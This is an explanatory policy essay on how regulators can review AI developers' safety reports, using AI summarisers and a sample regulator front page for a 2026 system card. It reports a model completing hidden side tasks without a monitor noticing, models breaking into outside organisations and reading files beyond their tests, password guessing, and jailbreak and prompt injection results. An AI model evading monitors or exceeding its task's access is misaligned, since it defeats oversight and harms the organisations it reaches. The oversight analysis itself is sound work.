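Even a company's own overseers may not use the power they have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He reviewed some of the report himself, using public material. Anthropic argued that it would notice if its models seriously misbehaved. Mowshowitz replied that it had failed to notice 141,006 test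 runs in which a model had unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a search. But he found many of the report's other claims "hard to evaluate as an outsider".

### Too few reviewers and too little time

There is a shortage of reviewers. METR examined one section of Anthropic's February report and left out the two on chemical and biological weapons, and it says it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity. If reviewing one section takes four people seven weeks, and six developers each publish four risk reports a year, reviewing one section of each report would take about 15 full-time staff. Reviewing five sections of each would take about 75, with expertise in subjects ranging from viruses to computer security.

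After the developer files the report, a regulator could choose one of its five sections at random for review. The developer would then have to make all five good enough to survive a review. With four reports a year, a section that was weak every time would have a 59% chance of being reviewed at least once. This works best if the regulator can act on what the reviewers find and also examines any section that looks unusually worrying.

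Delay is harder to fix. METR began its review of the research section on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April, 52 days later. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the general problem that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A drug can wait ten months for FDA review because it doesn't change in the meantime. A review that arrives after the next model comes out is partly out of date, though still useful if the developer plans to reuse the method.

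Reviewers could save time by starting before the model exists. Every flaw METR found in the survey's wording was there before anyone answered it, so METR could have objected while Anthropic was drafting the survey. METR had a list of its disagreements ready after 19 days. A regulator could publish a similar list at release, marked as provisional, and add the full review later.

Developers will object that reviewers might leak trade secrets or instructions for making weapons. This risk justifies limits on what reviewers publish, but reviewers can still say whether the withheld material changed their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, METR withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR also wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which confidential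 evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

Anthropic had more power in the reviews of its reports, because it could veto publication, a right METR hopes to remove in future. It didn't use the veto, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing had appeared. METR did reword one minor criticism in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

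A veto can affect a review even if no one uses it. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does need access to their models and documents, and a developer might not invite it back after a harsh review. Its May review used the word "inadequate", which is some evidence that METR isn't softening its criticism. But outsiders can't see what a reviewer chose to leave out, and other reviewers may have more to lose. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, because developers could no longer punish critics by denying them access.

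Regulators could also estimate how many flaws reviewers miss. Suppose two teams review the same report independently. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the two teams together found 16. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to spot the obvious flaws. If one team keeps missing serious flaws that others find, the regulator should stop sending it reports, whether the cause is inexperience or a wish to be invited back.

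## Using AI systems to read safety reports

Human reviewers are scarce and slow, but an AI model can process a 317-page system card in minutes. An official could ask the model for a two-page summary in plain English instead of reading the card. This is attractive because most officials would otherwise read only the developer's own summary, which in June left out the browser attacks.

A large study of company filings once seemed to support this approach. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to summarise 8,537 earnings calls and 1,790 annual report sections in which managers explain their results. The model cut the average section from about 17,900 words to 3,800. The researchers defined "bloat" as the share of text the model removed, which averaged 75% for the sections and 69% for the calls. Bloat was higher at companies that were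 losing money.

The researchers tested whether the summaries were useful to investors by counting positive and negative words and comparing the balance with how the share price moved over two days. The price movement was strongly connected with the tone of the summaries, but had little connection with the tone of the full annual report sections. The study isn't good evidence at present, because the researchers say in a notice on the paper that the findings are preliminary and that they are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

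Bloat would be a poor measure for safety reports because it counts everything the model leaves out as redundant. If a developer put the virus score of 74 on page 212 and the model left it out, the score would count as bloat. Kim and colleagues also found that summaries of upbeat documents were even more upbeat than the originals. They suggested that the model was removing empty caveats, but in a safety report a caveat may be the main finding.

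### Summaries that change the decision

More recent work on company filings is less encouraging. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, compress 300 sections of quarterly reports from large American companies to about 4% of their original length. At that rate, Anthropic's June card would shrink to about 4,000 words, or 20 minutes' reading. Two other AI models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral.

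Models made a different decision after reading the summary instead of the original in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they read the original a second time. The summaries were mostly plausible and factually sound, but they kept the headline results and dropped the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the originals and 9% in the summaries. Restoring the missing context changed 37% of the altered decisions back to the original one, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts were added.

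A summary of the June card might likewise include Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 falls below the higher biological threshold but leave out that the company said it was unsure.

Telling the model to preserve caveats reduced the share of changed decisions to 21.2%, so an official who wants a summary should at least include that instruction. The decision-makers in this study were AI models, and people might react differently to the same summaries. The study also didn't compare AI summaries with the companies' own, so a flawed AI summary could still be better than what most officials read now.

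### Spin and overstatement

An AI reader would be especially useful if it could discount spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that spin swayed all 22 models tested more than it had swayed clinicians in Boutron's research. The models read 30 of Boutron's cancer abstracts and the versions rewritten without spin. On a ten-point scale, they rated the treatments 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians.

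Some of that gap may come from the rewritten abstracts, which state bluntly that the treatment was "not more effective", so a sharply lower rating is reasonable. But the spun abstracts contained the same non-significant main result, and the models still rated those treatments much more favourably.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked. They were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. Even the models that were good at spotting spin were more swayed by it than the clinicians were. The models also passed spin on when they rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old's reading level. Other models rated the treatments in these rewrites more highly if the original abstract had contained spin.

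Asking a model to look for spin and then judge the treatment, in a single request, cut the average gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. This is the most useful practical result in the study, but the technique helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine. Reminding a model of its own earlier verdict on whether an abstract contained spin didn't help at all on that set. The second set is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin and may have left some in.

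Models can also overstate a report that contains no spin. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The study counted a summary as overgeneralising if it turned a result about particular people into a general claim, a past result into a present fact, or a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that certain doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes, and a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

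Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a comparison on 100 medical articles, the odds of a sweeping conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a sweeping conclusion. The Claude models were the exception, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals.

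The standard is strict because it counts a switch to the present tense, which is often harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't check whether the broader claims were true. But in a safety report, such a change can matter a great deal. An AI summary could turn "The filters stopped 1,988 of 2,000 test requests, all in English" into "the filters stop dangerous requests", and an official reading it would have no reason to ask about other languages.

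### What has changed in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. Related work from this year suggests that at least some newer models still have the problem. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, evaluated 1,800 clinical trial summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for doctors, patients and insurers. For all three models, the most common failure was a claim that the trial record didn't support. Connecting the models to a database of medical research made their summaries only slightly more faithful. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which covers ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, suggests that the problem may arise because models give sweeping scientific claims too much credit.

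The way an official words a request can also distort the answer. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model data to analyse and varied the instructions. When they asked for brutal criticism of a real effect, the model was unreasonably sceptical in 97% of its responses. When they pushed for significant results from a study too small to settle the question, the model was overconfident in every response that there was no effect. The second mistake would be dangerous in analysing a safety report, because the developer may have run too few tests to detect a problem.

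*FramingQA* (2026) similarly finds that models answer the same factual question differently when its wording assumes a particular answer. An official should therefore ask "How did the success rate of browser attacks change?" and avoid both "Why is the model safer?" and "What is the developer hiding?"

### Reports written for machines

If many officials start using AI to read safety reports, developers will start writing for AI, much as public companies have adapted their financial filings for software. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that automated downloads of companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms score as negative.

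To test whether machine readers caused this, Cao and colleagues compared companies before and after 2011, when Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that sound negative in finance, which investors' software could then count. Afterwards, the measured tone of companies with many machine readers changed relative to that of companies with few. The researchers used the arrival in 2018 of BERT, an early language model, as a second test. The effect was stronger at companies that needed to raise money and at those less likely to be sued. Software that analyses speech also rated executives at companies with many machine readers as more positive and excited.

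A modern AI model is harder to fool than a word counter, but a developer could run a draft report through the most popular models, see which findings appear in the summaries, and adjust the text until the summaries are reassuring. Every sentence could still be true, and a human reader might notice nothing odd. A regulator could make this harder by not revealing which models it uses or what it asks them.

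Companies may also respond by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that companies with more AI readers cut their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. One proposed reason is that AI errors make it harder for investors to tell when a company has deliberately left something out. Investors processed information faster, but the researchers found no evidence that its quality improved overall.

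### When the developer also supplies the reader

An official who asks ChatGPT to summarise OpenAI's system card, or Claude to summarise Anthropic's, is relying on the same company for both the report and the summary. The training data the company chose, or the answers it rewarded, could lead the model to favour its developer even if the company never instructed it to.

The closest evidence comes from the study by Lee and colleagues, in which different models slanted the same material in different ways. Some models' summaries made companies look better than the originals did, and others made them look worse. The study didn't examine whether models favor their developers, but it suggests that an official who uses only one model will get that model's slant without noticing it.

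A developer can also weaken a model's answers invisibly, as Anthropic initially arranged for some Fable 5 requests. That safeguard didn't target people reading safety reports, but an official would struggle to detect a similar one that did. An official who doubts a model's honesty also can't settle the matter by asking that model to summarise the evidence in its safety report.

Avoiding the developer's model may mean giving up some accuracy. Claude models were the most faithful summarisers in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, and a Claude model was the best at detecting spin in Yun's, so the most accurate model for reading Anthropic's reports might also be the one with a conflict of interest. A rival's model isn't neutral either. The best compromise is probably to use two models from different companies and look up the passages on which they disagree. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this,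 in which an AI agent compared summaries based on two models, checked their disagreements against the original and chose the better-supported one. The share of changed decisions fell to 19.5%, still nearly three times the rate from rereading.

AI developers send California's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office must limit who sees these summaries, so pasting one into a company's chatbot could break the rules. The office could instead download a model and run it on its own computers. The model's developer then couldn't see the text or change the model without the office knowing.

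### Questions with answers that an official can check

A summary is hard to check because an official has to read the original to find out what it missed. Other requests produce answers that the official can verify in minutes.

| Request | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which of these wording changes affect a threshold, safeguard or risk rating? | Read the old and new sentences side by side |
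| Which tests in the last report are missing from this one? | Search the new report for each test |
| Which passage supports this claim? Quote it and give the page | Search for the quotation and read the text around it |
| On which tests did this model do worse than the last one? | Look up both scores |

For the first request, ordinary document-comparison software can find every change. The model then only has to sort the changes by importance, and the official can skim those the model labels unimportant.

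The best evidence on missing tests comes from research on switched outcomes in medical trials. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested models on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes, asking whether each pair matched. For instance, a planned outcome of pain and knee movement doesn't match a reported outcome of pain alone. The combined vote of three small, older models was right 90% of the time.

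That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no match" would have been right 79% of the time. The two error rates are more informative. The models caught about 93% of the mismatches but also rejected about 21% of the true matches. If the last safety report had 100 tests and the developer has since dropped five, models with those error rates would flag about 25 tests as missing, including nearly all of the five. An official could look up 25 names in half an hour, which is much less work than comparing two 300-page reports.

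The researchers had already extracted the outcomes, but an official's model would first have to find the tests in a long report and might miss some. Ajdovec and colleagues also found that about one in ten of the models' explanations contained something made up. That is a good reason to ask for exact quotations, which the official can check by searching the report. A genuine quotation can still mislead out of context, so the official should read the whole paragraph it comes from.

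Regulators with access to the underlying data could also have an AI system redo the analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), three frontier models reanalysed published studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% to 83% of them, but closely matched the size of the original effect in only 24% to 34%. A mismatch could be the model's mistake or the original researchers', so a regulator who finds one should ask a specialist before concluding that a developer got its figures wrong.

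An AI tool's answer that nothing is missing from a safety report is the hardest kind to check, because the reader has no passage to look up. A regulator could test a tool by deleting 20 tests from a copy of an old report and counting how many the tool identifies as missing. Even if it caught all 20, it might still miss up to about one in seven such omissions in other reports, because 20 is a small sample.

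## One system card rewritten for a regulator

Developers could fit many of the results that an AI tool might miss in a long system card onto one page. The card that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good test case because it is candid but still hard to use. As in June, both names refer to the same model, and only vetted people and organisations get the Mythos version, which has looser limits on biology and hacking. The card is more than 200 pages long, and its four-page summary covers topics from weapons to the model's own welfare.

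Suppose an analyst in a state emergency office has to decide whether anything in the card calls for action this month. The sample front page below is written for her. It isn't an official form, and nobody has tested it on officials. It covers the three claims in Anthropic's summary that seem closest to her work. "Not stated" means Anthropic doesn't give the information in its section on that risk. Page numbers refer to the card.

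| | The model's own misbehaviour | Biological weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of a Claude model causing a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour is low | The model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Anthropic knows of no easy, general way round the public version's safeguards |
| Result, trials and comparison | No figure for the risk. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 (p. 107) | Biologists rated its help 2 out of 4 (median), no better than Mythos 5. Number of ratings: on a chart only (p. 19) | An automated attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time, against 4.6% for Fable 5. Eight runs per model (p. 57) |
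| Changed since the last model | Rating raised from very low in August, after Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests (p. 43) | Modest gains in ability. With filters off, it handled 73% of long conversations about these weapons properly, down from 94% (pp. 62–63) | Closer to the higher risk tier (p. 45). With safeguards off, 245 working attacks in 250 trials; Mythos 5 made 221 (p. 50) |
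| Strongest evidence against | Anthropic's own tests missed the incidents (p. 90) | Experts tested an earlier version, which may have been weaker than the released one (p. 32) | Four test sessions ended in a working attack, though not from Fable 5.1 alone (pp. 57–58) |
| Who outside checked | The rating: not stated. The UK AI Security Institute had no access before release. Anthropic gave no direct reason, but said only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now | Outside experts ran or graded tests. The conclusion: not stated. No UK institute access | Two firms under contract, and Gray Swan. No UK institute access |
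| What would change the conclusion | Not stated | Not stated. Anthropic lists four weaknesses, but no result that would show they had gone (pp. 32–33) | A way round the safeguards that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and greatly helps an attacker (p. 55) |

She could read this in about two minutes. Three phrases from Anthropic's summary show the difference in wording.

| Anthropic's summary | Front page | What the official can now see |
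|---|---|---|
| "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" | "Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests" | What the incidents were |
| "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty" | "Experts tested an earlier version, which may have been weaker" | One source of the doubt, and what to ask for |
| "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | "Four test sessions ended in a working attack" | That testers got part of the way |

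### The raised risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its other models, raised the risk rating to low a few weeks before this card came out. In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that it "now" rates the risk as low, so a reader could easily think that something about Mythos 5.1 caused the change. On page 43, Anthropic says it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation" even after the incidents. The official can therefore treat the new rating as a general warning about Claude models in tests, not as a sign that Anthropic found something alarming in this one.

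Two findings are candidates for the field on contrary evidence. The first comes from a test of whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its written reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used then. Anthropic concludes that the new model isn't much better at undermining the company's current oversight. That seems fair, but it depends on Anthropic improving its monitors as fast as its models.

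The second finding is more damaging. Anthropic says that outside evaluators caught the recent incidents and its own evaluations didn't. Much of the good news in the alignment chapter comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, including 4,100 simulated sessions that Claude Mythos 5 helped to run and also judged. Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, thinks no automated audit can fix this problem. If the tests can miss a model breaking into another organisation, a slightly better or worse score on them shouldn't change an emergency official's judgement very much.

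"Not stated" in the last field is a little harsh. Anthropic's argument for the rating is eight numbered claims in the August report, a separate 186-page document, and the card mostly lists updates to them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes in that report that many of the claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. That nearly answers the field, and Anthropic could have copied it into the card.

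### The biological threshold

Outside experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model to help judge whether it could stand in for scarce specialists. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). None of them gave it a 4. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

Anthropic also repeated the crop disease exercise from its June card, this time with five teams. The two teams with a plant disease specialist did slightly better than the three with a generalist, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results count against Anthropic's argument that its model can't replace specialists, although a written plan doesn't show that a team could carry it out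 in a laboratory.

Anthropic's case rests on four weaknesses: the model has few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreports published findings and makes plans that ignore practical limits. The experts mostly saw these weaknesses in an earlier version trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects they were somewhat worse in that version. It says similar weaknesses are easy to see in the released model, and that this doubt only modestly reduces its confidence. But in the virus example, the experts may have been looking at the 58. An official who knows no biology could ask Anthropic to repeat the exercise with a version closer to the released one.

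The fall from 94% to 73% is harder to find. In the summary, Anthropic writes that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in long conversations, "with some differences". On page 63 it lists biological weapons among the weaker subjects, but it gives the figures only in a chart. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* takes them from there. In Anthropic's own app, whose instructions make the model more careful, the fall was only from 92% to 89%. Neither test included the filters that Anthropic adds in normal use, so a member of the public is less likely to get bad answers than these figures suggest. The official should still know about the fall, because the model is now less likely to respond properly to a request that gets past the filters.

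The threshold may also have changed. The August report has a section headed "Updated threshold for development of novel biological and chemical weapons", and Mowshowitz says the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, leaving out other routes to a weapon. The June card already described the threshold in similar terms, so the change probably came before it. Anthropic doesn't mention the change in the biology section of the September card. A field that compares a model only with the previous one wouldn't show the change either.

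### What "critical" leaves out

A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks on four scales: how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. A critical jailbreak is severe on all four. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's sentence would therefore still be true if the company had found a jailbreak that was severe on three.

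The results are mostly reassuring. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. Neither got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The older Opus 4.8 usually answers the hacking requests that Anthropic's filters flag, so the company considers the public version of Fable 5.1 no better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

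Anthropic's summary leaves out where the underlying model stands on the company's own scale. On page 45 Anthropic places it in the lower of two tiers but says it is "getting closer to Tier 2", where a model can carry out hacking operations entirely by itself and develop new attack methods. Mowshowitz thinks it has probably reached that tier, but that the question makes little practical difference because Anthropic has applied strong safeguards anyway. It matters somewhat to an emergency official, whose office may have to plan for a stolen model or a less careful developer with a similar one.

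### The institute that had no access

The field on outside checks required information that the card did not contain. In June, Anthropic had printed the UK AI Security Institute's findings at length. The September card lists the institute on page 82 among the organisations that helped create a prompt injection test. An official who searched the card for the institute could easily conclude from this that it had examined the model.

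The UK AI Security Institute did not test Mythos 5.1, at least before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), drawing on a Financial Times story, reports that only American organisations vetted the model and that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Jones quotes the closest thing to an explanation from the company, a line in its launch post saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" while Anthropic worked with the US government to widen access. That line describes who may use the model and doesn't mention testing. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* states that the company hadn't publicly explained its decision.

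A possible reason emerged later that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their next releases from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Either the policy had exceptions or it was newer than the official suggested.

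The reason the British findings are missing matters to readers of the field, because a developer that follows a government's request has a better excuse than one that avoids a demanding examiner. Anthropic hasn't said which it did, so the front page can fairly record only "no direct reason".

### What is missing from the page

The biggest omission is everything outside the three claims. For example, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model trained not to refuse could run a simulated social media campaign to discourage voters. That version scored 29.5 out of 32, up from 24 for Mythos 5 and within the range of Anthropic's higher threshold for manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test is now too easy and its targets were simulated people. It also says the fully trained version refused such tasks. Two months before the November elections, some state officials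 would have cared more about this result than about biology. Whoever picks the claims can reassure or alarm a reader through that choice alone.

The six fields also have no place for a finding that doesn't belong to any claim. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 computer tasks that required a login but didn't provide a password, the model tried to guess one in every run. The company's other recent models did the same, and some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing. Anthropic reports this on page 100 but not in the summary. A finding like this would need a catch-all field.

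Some of the omitted information is reassuring. The hacking column includes the 245 attacks that the model made with its safeguards off, but not that an older model answers most flagged requests in the public version. An analyst in a hurry could conclude that anyone with an account can now produce attacks on demand. A critic writing the page could deliberately create that impression using only true statements.

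### Fields that a developer could still spin

The field for results is the easiest to bend, because a developer usually has several to choose from. Suppose the page had included prompt injection, the attack that uses hidden instructions. Each of these figures for Fable 5.1 is the success rate of attacks without the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products:

- 0.1% for a single attempt on a fixed set of known attacks
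- 9.3% for an attacker trained on the coding tasks in the test
- 57% for a stronger version of that attacker

The extra protections cut the last two to about 2% and 13%. In its summary, Anthropic mentions the first test and calls the model its most robust yet on that test. A critic would quote the 57% and might omit that Fable 5 scored 87% on the same test, or that the attacker had practised on those tasks. The regulator should name the test in advance or ask for both the best and worst results.

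The field on outside checks can also mislead if a developer enters only the checker's name. For Anthropic's claim about automated AI research, the entry could be just "METR", whose findings Anthropic's summary describes as "consistent with this assessment". But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, with a few tests of its own over ten working days, and states in a footnote that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Developers should therefore have to state what the outsider checked as well as who it was.

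A developer can answer what would change its mind by repeating a definition, as the hacking column does. That answer is accurate, but it lets Anthropic keep its conclusion after finding almost any jailbreak short of the worst. A better answer would give a number, such as the automated attacker's success rate at which Anthropic would delay a release.

### What only an outsider could add

The UK institute's earlier work shows what may have been missed without it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's hacking safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Still, a page built from Anthropic's own tests would not have included that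 number, and the institute had no comparable figure for Mythos 5.1 when that model came out.

Outside evaluators also need access to the right version of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the earlier Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now says that external evaluations must run with its filters on, as part of tighter security. This makes sense for testing what the public gets, but it can hide what the underlying model does. In the test with the 9.3% result, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, so an official could mistake a result that mostly reflects the older model for a measure of the new one.

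The hardest part is knowing whether the "strongest evidence against" is really the strongest. Anthropic tried an unusual check on its alignment chapter by giving Claude Mythos 5 a draft and access to many of the company's internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was "an accurate and unusually candid summary" but questioned what the company had chosen to include. Anthropic had reported one case, caught by an outside partner, in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment, but had left out specific accounts of two other observations that staff had grouped with it.

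Anthropic published this criticism and replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe the two observations, and that neither was as concerning as the one it reported. An official can't check either statement, though both may well be true. A review by the developer's own model isn't independent, however frank it is. A human reviewer with the same access and no tie to Anthropic could read both accounts in an afternoon and tell the official whether they belonged on the front page.
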